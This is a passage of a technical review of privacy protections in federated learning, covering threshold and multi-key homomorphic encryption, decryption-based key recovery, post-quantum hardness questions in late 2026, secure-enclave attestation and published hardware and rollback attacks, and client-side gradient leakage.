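Threshold encryption divides the power to decrypt among the clients. Each client $i$ draws a secret $s_i$, and the decryption key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody computes. The clients derive a collective public key from their secrets, and everyone encrypts under it. To decrypt a ciphertext $(a, b)$, each client publishes $a s_i$ plus fresh noise. Adding all these partial decryptions to $b$ gives the same result as decrypting with the whole key, apart from the noise.

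In the example, suppose A holds 61 and B holds 62, which add up to the key 123. For the encrypted sum $(359, 972)$, A computes $359 \times 61$, which is 899 modulo 1000, and B computes $359 \times 62$, which is 258 modulo 1000. Adding both to 972 gives 129 modulo 1000, as before. Without the noise, anyone could divide 899 by 359 (modulo 1000) and learn A's secret.

A server with one accomplice can no longer decrypt anything. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues define security against an honest-but-curious adversary that controls all clients but one and may learn only what can be inferred from its own inputs and the result. Such an adversary can still recover the last client's update by subtracting its own inputs from the result, as it can with masks.

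The clients together can still decrypt any ciphertext, including that of a single update. If a malicious server passed off one client's ciphertext as the sum and the others helped to decrypt it, they would expose that client's update. An encrypted update looks like an encrypted sum, so the clients would need a way to verify the server's addition. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues mention research on such verification, but their own protocol assumes that the server adds the updates correctly.

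Decryption also requires every client to participate, so one lost connection can block a round. This is tolerable among a dozen hospitals with permanent servers, the protocol's intended setting, but much less so among phones.

### A separate key for each client

In multi-key schemes, each client encrypts under its own key, and the server can still add the ciphertexts. These schemes overlap with threshold encryption. Correia and colleagues describe xMK-CKKS, a variant of CKKS in which clients have separate keys but derive a shared public key from them, and the server needs a decryption share from each client. A successor, ftxMK-CKKS, tolerates client dropouts.

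In *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the server a key too. The server decrypts the aggregate with help from the online clients, so it learns the sum, as in secure aggregation. The stated goal is that even a server colluding with all but two of the clients learns only the sum of the remaining two updates. A client sends nothing if it finds that it is alone in a round, but this check wouldn't detect a round filled with invented clients, and the analysis assumes an honest-but-curious server. The construction also isn't a standard encryption scheme, so it needs independent review before anyone relies on it.

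The September 2026 follow-up paper by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues drops the collective public key. Each client encrypts under its own secret key, and the clients decrypt only the combined result. The protocol can compute only averages, but it avoids most of the extra noise that threshold schemes otherwise need.

### Why decrypted results can reveal the key

The noise is a response to a weakness that Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published in 2021. The usual definition of security for encryption, IND-CPA, assumes the attacker can obtain ciphertexts of messages it chooses but never sees a decrypted result. That assumption fits a server that sees only ciphertexts, but not clients who decrypt jointly without knowing the key, or a server that later receives the decrypted model.

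Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stricter definition, IND-CPA<sup>D</sup>, in which the attacker also sees the decryption of honestly computed ciphertexts. The attacker knows the inputs and could work out the result itself, so seeing the result decrypted should teach it nothing new. CKKS fails this test. In the example, an observer who has the encrypted sum $(359, 972)$ and is told the unrounded result, 12.9, can write

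$$972 + 359\,s = 129 \pmod{1000}$$

The key is the only unknown in this equation, because the result includes the error that was supposed to make the equation unusable. If the observer is told 13, the error could still be anything from −5 to 4. Ten possibilities are easy to try, but a real ciphertext has thousands of coefficients, each with its own error, so there are far too many combinations to try.

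According to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, two papers from 2024 showed that exact schemes such as BFV, which seemed immune because they round the error away, are vulnerable if decryption sometimes fails. An attacker who sees a wrong result learns that the error has crossed a rounding boundary, and can recover the key from enough such failures. The papers demonstrated key recovery against several widely used software libraries. Threshold schemes are especially exposed because the participants see the sum of the partial decryptions before it is rounded.

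The standard remedy is smudging, in which each client adds so much noise to its partial decryption that the original error becomes undetectable. The recommended noise has a variance $2^\lambda$ times that of the original error, typically with $\lambda = 128$ (a security parameter, unrelated to the $\lambda$ in Paillier's scheme). For ten clients and polynomials with 8,192 coefficients, the formulas of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues give a maximum error of about 25 bits without smudging and about 92 bits with it. Every number in the ciphertext must be long enough to hold that noise as well as the message. In their follow-up paper, they estimate that smudging can easily double the amount of data clients send.

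One of the 2024 papers concluded that smudging would make threshold CKKS less useful than threshold BFV, because the noise would swamp the decimals. But Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found that, for averaging, the two schemes need ciphertexts of about the same size at the same precision, and that CKKS does better when the precision is very high. They published this result in 2024 and posted the paper in 2026. Their analysis assumes that clients and server perform exactly the prescribed additions. Their newer protocol, with one key per client, tracks the encryption errors and cancels them during decryption, so ordinary small noise is enough.

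Morona-Mínguez and colleagues also suggest that the noise left in a CKKS result might provide some differential privacy. But they give no $\varepsilon$ for their averaging protocol, so for now the noise shouldn't count as output privacy.

### Measured costs and hybrid schemes

Encrypted numbers take up much more space than plain ones. In one configuration that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues tested, each coefficient has 240 bits and a ciphertext consists of two polynomials, so every entry of an update takes 480 bits. An update with 1.6 million entries would grow from 6.6 megabytes as 32-bit numbers to about 98 megabytes when encrypted. By comparison, the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues less than doubled the traffic.

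Hybrid schemes aim to reduce the upload. In the system of Correia and colleagues, clients encrypt their updates with the conventional cipher PASTA, whose ciphertexts are barely larger than the data, and encrypt only the PASTA key under BFV. The server runs PASTA's decryption procedure on encrypted data, which turns each PASTA ciphertext into a BFV ciphertext without revealing the update. The server can then add the results as usual.

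The table compares processing times per round, excluding training. The threshold times come from a laptop processor and the others from a rented cloud machine.

| System | Entries per update | Each client encrypts | Each client decrypts | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold BFV or CKKS, 16 clients (Morona-Mínguez and colleagues) | 1,638,400 | 1.1 s | 2.5 s | 0.24 s |
| BFV with a shared key, 4 clients (Correia and colleagues) | about 8,000 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.09 s |
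| PASTA and BFV with a shared key, 4 clients (Correia and colleagues) | about 8,000 | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 5,804 s |

Correia and colleagues report that the hybrid cut each client's upload by a factor of more than 2,000 compared with BFV alone, but this comparison probably overstates its advantage. According to Costa and colleagues, a client in this system uploads about 1.8 megabytes, almost all of it the BFV-encrypted key. A single BFV ciphertext with the same settings can hold 16,384 numbers, twice as many as the whole model contains. An efficient BFV system could have sent the update itself in roughly the same space, so most of the saving seems to come from a baseline that packed its numbers inefficiently. The times in the table also suggest this, since the threshold system encrypts 200 times as many entries in a third of the time.

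A hybrid should save more communication with larger models, because the client sends the key only once, regardless of the update's length. But the server's work grows in proportion to the model's size. Converting 8,000 entries took 24 minutes per client, and at that rate a model with a million entries would take about 50 hours per client and round. The conversions could run in parallel, which Correia and colleagues leave to future work. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits was 97.6%, compared with 98.9% without encryption. The tight number format limited a round to four clients with 63 batches each.

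The repairs by Costa and colleagues add little overhead. Masking the key takes 0.018 seconds, and the extra layer of encryption takes a client under 0.4 seconds and increases its upload by 22% to 31%. In all of these systems the client trains in plaintext, which took 10.7 seconds regardless of the encryption.

Partial encryption reduces the overhead further. The client encrypts only some entries of the update, ideally those that reveal the most about its data, and sends the rest in plaintext. If it encrypts a tenth of the entries, it avoids about nine tenths of the overhead. But the guarantee no longer covers the whole update, and choosing which entries to encrypt is difficult. In the single-neuron example, encrypting only the bias gradient prevents the division that recovers the input. But the weight gradient, still in plaintext, is the input multiplied by an unknown number, so if the input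 were a photograph, an observer would see it with the wrong contrast. Unlike full encryption, partial encryption also depends on predicting the attack, so a selection that defeats current gradient inversion methods may fail against later ones.

### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

These guarantees last only as long as the underlying mathematical problems remain hard. Paillier encryption relies on factoring, the Diffie-Hellman key agreement in secure aggregation relies on the discrete logarithm, and BFV and CKKS rely on Ring-LWE. A large quantum computer would solve the first two problems efficiently, so standards bodies have been moving to others, mainly lattice problems.

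In February 2020 researchers used ordinary computers to factor RSA-250, a challenge number of 829 bits. Keys in serious use are much longer. Costa and colleagues, for example, needed 3,072 bits for their RSA layer to match the strength of their other encryption. Factoring an 829-bit number doesn't threaten 3,072-bit Paillier keys.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US institute NIST. They named no algorithm, so it is unclear from the statement whether Paillier encryption or Diffie-Hellman is affected. Both companies plan to move their systems to the NIST standards by the first half of 2027. On 2 December, they had joined Google, Apple and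 four other companies in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which backs the US government's call for a faster transition.

In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of the lattice problem Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE, which it describes as unrelated to those weaknesses. The algorithm's running time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected of any attack. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) concluded that the two problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he noted that the attack is impractical and that less structured lattice problems apparently remain unbroken.

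Against the NIST standards, the attack currently performs worse than older ones. A group of cryptographers estimates in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) stresses that the advantage appears only with extremely large polynomials and advises users of the standards to do nothing for now.

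The attack might threaten BFV and CKKS more than the NIST standards. They use the same family of polynomials, but with 8,192 or 16,384 coefficients in the configurations above, compared with 256 to 1,024 in the standards. The attack gains its advantage as that number grows. CIRG's estimate covers only the NIST standards, and the computation the attack needs also depends on other settings. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later note by Aaronson that this computation grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of polynomials in the underlying problem. Until someone works out how much computation the attack needs against BFV and CKKS, it would be wrong to call them broken or to assume that the reassurance about the standards applies to them.

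Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes for ordinary computers. Separately, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, uses results from other recent preprints to derive a faster attack for ordinary computers on some forms of Ring-LWE. The attack depends on those results being correct, and it is faster than existing methods only at astronomical sizes.

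An attacker can also record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once advances in mathematics or hardware make that possible. This matters for medical records, which stay sensitive for decades. If the server in Bonawitz and colleagues' masking protocol stored the messages it relays between clients and could later break Diffie-Hellman, it could recompute the pairwise masks, decrypt the shares and rebuild each client's own mask. It could then read every update it had stored, without any client colluding.

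Many network connections already use ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for exchanging keys. This protects recorded traffic from outsiders but not from the server, which decrypts the traffic. The key agreement between the clients therefore has to change too, and the change protects only later rounds. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker who solves one still can't read the data.

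## Secure enclaves at the server

Masks and homomorphic encryption keep individual updates unreadable as long as they are on the server. With an enclave, a program on the server decrypts the updates and adds them, while the hardware stops the server's operator from looking inside the enclave. This is fast, and the program can also add noise or discard suspicious updates. But clients have to trust the chip, the program and the way the operator feeds data into it.

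### Isolation, memory encryption and attestation

Whoever controls a server's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can normally read the memory of every program on the server. An enclave blocks their access to part of that memory. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine can run existing software with few changes, but the protected area then includes an operating system, so there is more code to inspect.

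The processor enforces the isolation by checking the owner of each page, or small block, of memory. SEV-SNP records each page's owner in the Reverse Map Table, and the hypervisor cannot overwrite a page that the table assigns to a protected machine.

The processor also encrypts whatever it writes to the memory chips, so someone who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. This encryption has two weaknesses. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google point out in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) that AMD's version is deterministic, meaning the same content at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell whether a write changed anything. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues report in *DDRop* (2026) that the memory encryption in AMD's and Intel's server technologies does not guarantee freshness. If an old ciphertext is still in place when the program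 expects a new one, the processor decrypts it without detecting the error.

Attestation lets a client remotely check which program an enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of its initial memory contents, called the measurement, so a different program gives a different measurement. On request, the hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and a little data from the program, usually a public key. The manufacturer certifies the chip's signing key.

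### What a client checks before it encrypts

An enclave protects an update only if the client encrypts it for the right program. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The program in the enclave generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The hardware signs a report with the measurement and the public key.
3. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
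4. The client compares the measurement with the values it accepts.
5. The client encrypts its update with the public key from the report.

If the operator runs a different program, the measurement changes and step 4 fails. If the operator substitutes its own public key, the signature no longer matches the report and step 3 fails.

A measurement is a hash that identifies the enclave's program but doesn't show what the program does. If the operator publishes the source code, outsiders can read it, compile it and check that the resulting hash matches the measurement. Without that inspection, attestation gives little assurance, because a genuine enclave running a program that logs every update would also produce a valid report.

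Attestation also doesn't establish where the machine is or who has access to it, so a client can't tell whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual protocol for secure connections. An attacker could divert a connection so that the client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Encrypting directly to a key in the report, as in step 5, should avoid depending on the connection, but it still doesn't show the client where the machine is or who has access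 to it.

### Papaya

*PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Meta that gives the enclave as little work as possible. The system was designed to let phones train without waiting for one another, which the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues doesn't allow. The server revises the model each time it has received a set number of updates (100 in many of the tests), whichever phones sent them. Huba and colleagues used the system to train a next-word prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones.

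Moving whole updates into an enclave is slow. The Papaya paper estimates that, for a 20-megabyte model, the transfer would take about 0.65 seconds for 100 clients and 6.5 seconds for 1,000. In Papaya, each client therefore generates a mask from a 16-byte random seed, then sends the masked update to the ordinary server and the encrypted seed to the enclave. The server adds up the masked updates while the enclave regenerates and adds up the masks. Once at least $t$ clients have contributed, the enclave releases the total of the masks, and the server subtracts it from the total of the masked updates.

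Suppose clients A and B have updates 5 and 8 and masks 20 and 55. The server receives 25 and 63, which add up to 88. The enclave releases the sum of the masks, 75, and the server subtracts it to get 13, the sum of the updates. The server never sees either mask separately. With 1,000 clients and a 20-megabyte model, 16 kilobytes of seeds enter the enclave and one 20-megabyte mask comes out, whereas sending in the updates themselves would move 20 gigabytes.

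The attestation report also covers the protocol's public parameters, including the threshold $t$. Otherwise, the operator could run the genuine program with $t = 1$ and read every update.

Huba and colleagues base their security proof on an ideal functionality in which the server receives the list of clients, picks any subset of at least $t$, and receives the sum of that subset's updates. An operator can therefore exclude clients at will. As with masks, an operator who invents $t-1$ clients can subtract their updates from the sum and read the one real client's update. The protocol adds no noise to prevent this, and Huba and colleagues leave differential privacy to future work.

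Huba and colleagues at Meta say the source code for Papaya's enclave is published in advance with its hash so that outsiders can rebuild and check it, but Eichner and colleagues at Google write that Papaya does not provide external verifiability. In either case, the hardware is a single point of failure, because anyone who can read the seeds in the enclave can unmask the updates on the server.

### Confidential Federated Computations

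Eichner and colleagues designed a system that also controls what happens to an upload after it arrives. Its central component is the ledger, a program that runs in an enclave, holds the decryption keys and records every use of the data.

A client downloads its task, an access policy and the ledger's attestation report. The policy lists which programs may process the upload, with which settings and how often. If the client accepts both the policy and the report, it encrypts its result, permanently binding the policy to it, and uploads it to ordinary storage. A processing program in another enclave must then present its own attestation to the ledger, which releases the decryption key only if the program matches the policy and permitted uses remain. The client has to verify only the ledger, because the ledger does the remaining checks.

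In one example policy, a first program may select data once, and a second may compute one differentially private sum with $\varepsilon \le 1$ and $\delta \le 10^{-15}$. No other program can get the key.

This improves on the Gboard models described by Daly and colleagues, where users rely on Google's server to add the noise honestly. Here the client can check before uploading that the attested program will add the noise. Unlike masks alone, the noise also helps protect against invented clients. The program limits the size of each client's contribution and adds enough noise to hide a contribution of that size, even if the operator made up all the others.

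The ledger stores the record of past uses together with the private keys, so an operator who restarts it to erase the record also destroys the keys and makes the data unreadable. To avoid losing data whenever a machine crashes, Google keeps several copies of the ledger that agree on the current state through a consensus protocol.

Time limits are harder to enforce because an enclave has no trustworthy clock. The ledger is meant to delete keys after their expiry dates. Clients check that the ledger's time is roughly right before they upload, but the operator could supply outdated times afterwards and keep the data decryptable for longer than promised.

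Clients also need a way to decide which programs and policies to accept. In the stronger of the two options Eichner and colleagues describe, Google signs them and records the signatures in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Anyone who watches the log can find every program that a client might accept. Google could still sign a harmful program, but doing so would leave public evidence. Eichner and colleagues suggest that clients could also require an independent auditor's signature, but the production system did not do this as of March 2025. The software that performs the checks on the phone is not attested. Google publishes the source code for this software, but users have to trust that their apps contain the same code.

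The architecture also allows phones to upload encrypted data and enclaves to compute the gradients, so it can train models too large for a phone. However, the data then leaves the client. If the hardware's protection failed, an attacker would get the data itself and wouldn't need gradient inversion.

### One-message aggregation inside an enclave

In May 2026 Google announced a system that does not depend on the hardware alone for confidentiality. Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe it in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. Clients encrypt their data with a lattice scheme before sending it, and the enclave program adds the ciphertexts without decrypting them individually. Each client sends one message and can then go offline, as in the Willow protocol of Bell-Clark and colleagues.

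The simplified lattice scheme from the discussion of homomorphic encryption shows how this can work. Suppose clients A and B have their own keys $s_A$ and $s_B$ but use the same public number $a$. Adding their ciphertexts gives

$$b_A + b_B = \Delta(m_A + m_B) + (e_A + e_B) - a(s_A + s_B) \pmod q$$

The sum of the keys decrypts the sum of the messages but neither message separately, because it doesn't reveal $s_A$ or $s_B$. In Google's protocol, small committees of clients hold the information needed to decrypt the aggregate, which also contains noise for differential privacy.

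To read individual contributions, an attacker who broke the enclave would also have to corrupt enough committee members or break the lattice encryption. In Papaya and the original Confidential Federated Computations, breaking the enclave is enough to read them.

Gascón and Raykova don't say how large the committees are or how many members must be honest, so it is hard to judge how much protection the second layer provides. If an operator could fill a committee with invented clients, the hardware would again be the only protection. The first application is also much simpler than model training. It collects statistics on how well SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content, is working. The announcement includes no measurements for updates with millions of entries.

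### Attacks that need access to the machine

An enclave guarantees that the operator learns nothing from the uploads except what the attested program releases, but only if the hardware works correctly, someone has inspected the program, the enclave's state is current and the operator delivers the inputs honestly. Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware's protections since October 2025.

Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed an attack called TEE.fail (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). They extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The attack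 requires physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, and it takes three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a stolen update because it lets an attacker sign reports for a program that runs without any protection, and the client's signature check still succeeds. TEE.fail demonstrated this with NVIDIA GPU workloads that passed attestation while running outside the protected environment. One compromised machine might therefore let an attacker deceive clients of other servers, unless the manufacturer revokes the key or the clients accept only particular machines.

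Intel and AMD both published advisories on the attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data. AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

DDRop, from September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, used $159 of parts to build an interposer that drops selected memory writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, they used it to switch another customer's protected machine into debug mode and could then read its memory without changing its attestation status. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, so that it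 passed attestation. A stronger integrity setting in TDX prevents the first attack but not the second.

DDRop also affects SGX on servers and AMD SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the device, and can then work remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues informed Intel and AMD before publishing. AMD's position on physical attacks would exclude DDRop from the scope of SEV-SNP as well.

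In Confidential Federated Computations, Eichner and colleagues set physical attacks aside because they require "a very high degree of sophistication" and have no known mitigation. There is still no known mitigation, but these results make the first reason hard to maintain, since the parts cost $159 and De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the design. The need for physical access rules out most outside hackers, but not the company that owns the data centre, its technicians, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, or a government that can compel access.

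### Attacks through the host's software

Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA published StackWarp, an attack in which a malicious host changes how a program runs inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Three more attacks on SEV-SNP followed between April and November.

The Fabricked and Mior attacks, both from ETH Zurich, interfere with how the processor sets up its protections. When the server starts, a security co-processor fills in the Reverse Map Table. The attacks misdirect the co-processor's memory traffic so that part of the table remains unprotected, and the hypervisor can then change it. According to Tom's Hardware, Fabricked gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports. The research team's own page, XCA's *Mior* (2026), describes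 the same results for Mior.

Skyfall, an attack by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that a protected machine leaves in the processor's cache. The team's page, *SKYFALL*, traces the leak to gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of attacks. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) gives the test results and the dates of AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall.

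| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers showed | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Altered a program's execution inside a protected machine | Processor updates, released from July 2025 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | Read and changed protected memory and forged attestation, with a 100% success rate | Firmware fix |
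| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts; separately, forged attestation | Firmware dated 12 August; platform firmware for server makers planned for December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered a test machine's register contents and disk-encryption key | Processor update dated 12 August; platform firmware for server makers planned for November |

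The team tested Mior on just one Zen 5 processor, whose BIOS it had modified, and only suspects that the two previous generations are vulnerable. For Skyfall, the researchers made the test machine pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would need another technique to catch that moment.

AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to cover Fabricked, rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that require administrator rights, which makes sense for most software but not for enclaves, because they are meant to keep the administrator out. A client that relies on an enclave should therefore treat such flaws as more serious than their official scores suggest.

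Software and firmware fixes can work against attacks from the host's software, but a client benefits only if it refuses servers that lack them. The client can use attestation to require a minimum firmware version, so that an unpatched machine fails the check. No patched version exists for TEE.fail, which AMD doesn't plan to fix.

Stale data can also be a problem without an interposer. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that a malicious hypervisor can make the security co-processor read outdated memory, losing a protected machine's most recent changes. As with DDRop, the data can be wrong even when the encryption is intact.

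### What memory accesses reveal

The host may be able to see which parts of an enclave's memory the program uses, even when it can't read the contents. This can expose information about sparse updates, in which clients save bandwidth by listing only the entries that changed. The program adds each listed value to the matching position in the total, so an observer who sees the positions learns which entries the client sent, though not their values.

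In the model with one weight per vocabulary word, these positions correspond to the words the user typed. If each weight takes four bytes, a standard 4,096-byte page holds the weights of 1,024 words, so seeing which page the program accessed narrows a word down to 1,024 candidates. Seeing which 64-byte cache line (the unit in which processors move data) it accessed narrows the word down to 16.

TDXRay, published in April 2026, achieves both levels of detail using only software on the host, tracing the memory accesses of Intel TDX virtual machines by page and by cache line. In its bulletin *TDXRay*, AMD describes the techniques as already known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and advises developers to write programs whose timing does not depend on secret data. Eichner and colleagues also note that AMD leaves protection against page tracking to the software in the virtual machine, and that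 their own system did not yet include such protection.

In OLIVE (2023), Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa showed that memory accesses during federated learning can reveal the positions of the values in a sparse update, which can be enough to infer which categories of data a client holds. They proposed aggregation algorithms whose memory accesses follow the same pattern whatever the updates contain. Oblivious RAM can protect any program by randomising its memory accesses, but Eichner and colleagues warn that it adds significant overhead.

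The simplest defence is to send every entry, including the zeros, so that the program touches every position for every client, but this gives up the bandwidth savings. Papaya should avoid the leak in the same way, because its enclave generates full-length masks from random seeds and never handles the updates. Its memory accesses therefore can't depend on which entries changed.

### Two sums that differ by one client

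An operator can misuse an enclave without breaking the chip's security. All messages to and from the enclave pass through the operator's software, which can't read or forge them but can delay or discard them. If the program saves its state outside the enclave, the operator can also restart it from an older copy (a rollback). The old copy is genuine, so it passes the enclave's checks unless something else records which copy is the latest.

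*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a server operator can do in federated learning by holding back clients' updates. Some systems wait for a fixed time and then aggregate whatever has arrived. If the operator holds back every update except one, the result is that client's update alone. A minimum group size prevents this if the other clients are real.

Requiring a minimum number of clients in each aggregation doesn't stop the operator from working out one client's update by subtraction. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 5, 8 and 4, and the enclave requires at least two clients. The operator first lets the enclave add all three updates, which gives 17. The operator then restores the enclave's earlier state, holds back C's message and runs the aggregation again, which gives 13. The difference, 4, is C's update.

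Each sum is a legitimate result that satisfies the minimum. The program is the one the client attested, and nobody has decrypted anything outside the enclave. Larger groups don't help, since the difference between a sum over 1,000 clients and a sum over 999 of them is also a single update. If the enclave releases averages, the operator multiplies each by its number of clients first. With $G_k$ as the average over $k$ clients and $G_{k-1}$ as the average without client $j$, the update is

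$$x_j = k\,G_k - (k-1)\,G_{k-1}$$

In the example, this is $3 \times \tfrac{17}{3} - 2 \times \tfrac{13}{2} = 4$. This is exact when all clients have equal weight.

Wu and colleagues also consider Krum, a rule that resists manipulated updates by selecting the one update most similar to the others. Krum's output is already one client's update, so an operator needs the replay only to learn which client sent it.

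Eichner and colleagues had described the subtraction attack in 2024 and explained why noise alone doesn't stop it. If the enclave draws new noise for each run, the operator can repeat the runs and average the noise away. Reusing the same noise is worse, because adding 3 to both sums, for example, gives 20 and 16, which still differ by exactly 4. Their ledger therefore limits how often a program can use an upload, and its record has to survive rollbacks.

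The masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues avoids this problem because an honest client releases its shares for only one list of participants per round, and the server can't roll the client back. With an enclave, the memory of what has already happened is on the operator's machine. (Aggregates from successive rounds can also reveal information about a client, but that requires no rollback and affects every method.)

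Wu and colleagues classify Papaya and OLIVE as vulnerable to both biased client selection and replayed aggregation. They classify a Google design with a ledger, apparently Confidential Federated Computations, as vulnerable only to biased selection. They based these classifications on analysis of the designs and didn't attack Papaya in their experiments. Papaya's enclave releases one total and then ignores further requests, so a replay would work only if the operator could restore the enclave to its state before the release. In Google's design, an operator who excludes most clients still gets a result with enough noise to protect the ones who remain.

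### Several enclaves with a shared record

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose a system, also called DIST-FL, with $2f+1$ servers, of which up to $f$ may be malicious. Each server has an enclave, and together they keep a record in which they can add entries but not remove them. In each round, one server acts as leader. Its enclave computes the aggregate, encrypts it and commits it to the record before anyone can use it. The record accepts only one result per round, so running the aggregation again reveals nothing new.

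To stop the leader from leaving clients out, DIST-FL requires the leader to send the other servers a list of the updates it has received. They reply with any that are missing, and the leader's enclave waits for confirmation from $f+1$ servers before it starts. With five servers and at most two malicious ones, the leader needs three confirmations. At least one comes from an honest server, which supplies the updates that the leader withheld.

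Wu and colleagues tested the system on 50 cloud machines with Intel SGX in three data centres, with up to 3,400 simulated clients. The table shows how long each design trained and the accuracy it reached. Wu and colleagues stopped training the last two designs early because progress was slow.

| Design | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave | 1,210 s | 84.2% |
| DIST-FL | 2,350 s | 84% |
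| Several enclaves that record every individual update | 2,480 s (stopped) | 33% |
| Secure multiparty computation among three servers | 2,097 s (stopped) | 39% |

Protection against rollback and exclusion made each round take 1.7 times as long as with a single enclave for a 0.9-megabyte model and about twice as long for a 13.1-megabyte one. Multiparty computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL for the smallest model but took about four times as long for larger ones. This comparison is a poor guide to the speed of secure aggregation with masks, which is a much lighter protocol than the general-purpose one tested.

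DIST-FL also protects the quality of the model. In a test on one image collection, an attacker excluded clients that held a particular kind of image. A system with one enclave then recognised 12.5% of those images, compared with 84% for DIST-FL.

The guarantee holds only if at least $f+1$ of the servers are controlled by people who won't cooperate with the attacker, because a company that operates all of them can roll them all back together. Wu and colleagues also assume that every client is authenticated, which rules out fake clients, and that nobody can read an enclave's memory. The extra servers make that last assumption riskier. Every enclave can derive the key that protects the clients' updates in a round, so an attacker with a working hardware attack can target whichever of the $2f+1$ machines is easiest to reach.

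## What leaks on the client before encryption

Masks, homomorphic encryption and server enclaves protect an update only once the client has masked or encrypted it. In nearly all the systems described so far, the client computes the update on unencrypted data, so someone who can watch this computation sees the same numbers whichever technique is used afterwards. Such an observer may have little reason to look at gradients, however, because the training data is on the same device.

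### Three types of leakage

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning*, classify gradient leakage by where the attacker reads the gradient:

- Type 0 happens at the server. The attacker reads a client's update after it arrives and before the server combines it with the others.
- Type 1 happens on the client after local training. The attacker reads the finished update before the client encrypts it.
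- Type 2 happens on the client during local training. The attacker reads the gradient of one training example before the client averages it with the rest of the batch.

Types 0 and 1 expose the same numbers in two places, and type 2 exposes more. Local step $\ell$ uses $\bar g_\ell$, the average of the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_B$ of the $B$ examples in its batch. After $L$ steps, the finished update is $\Delta = -\eta(\bar g_1 + \dots + \bar g_L)$. A type 1 attacker gets only $\Delta$, which combines $B \times L$ per-example gradients, while a type 2 attacker gets each $g_j$ separately.

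In the single-neuron example with the inputs $(2, 5)$ and $(6, 1)$, a type 2 attacker recovers both inputs exactly. If the client takes one training step on both inputs together, a type 1 attacker recovers only the mixture $(3, 4)$.

Wei and colleagues assume that the connection to the server is encrypted and that clients follow the training procedure. The server may try to infer data from individual updates, and someone with access to the client may read the results of local training, either during training or afterwards.

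### The argument and its premises

The case that secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption and server enclaves leave the client exposed rests on four premises:

1. Masking and encryption act on a finished update.
2. Local training works on unencrypted data.
3. Someone other than the client's owner can read the memory that training uses.
4. Gradients reveal the examples behind them.

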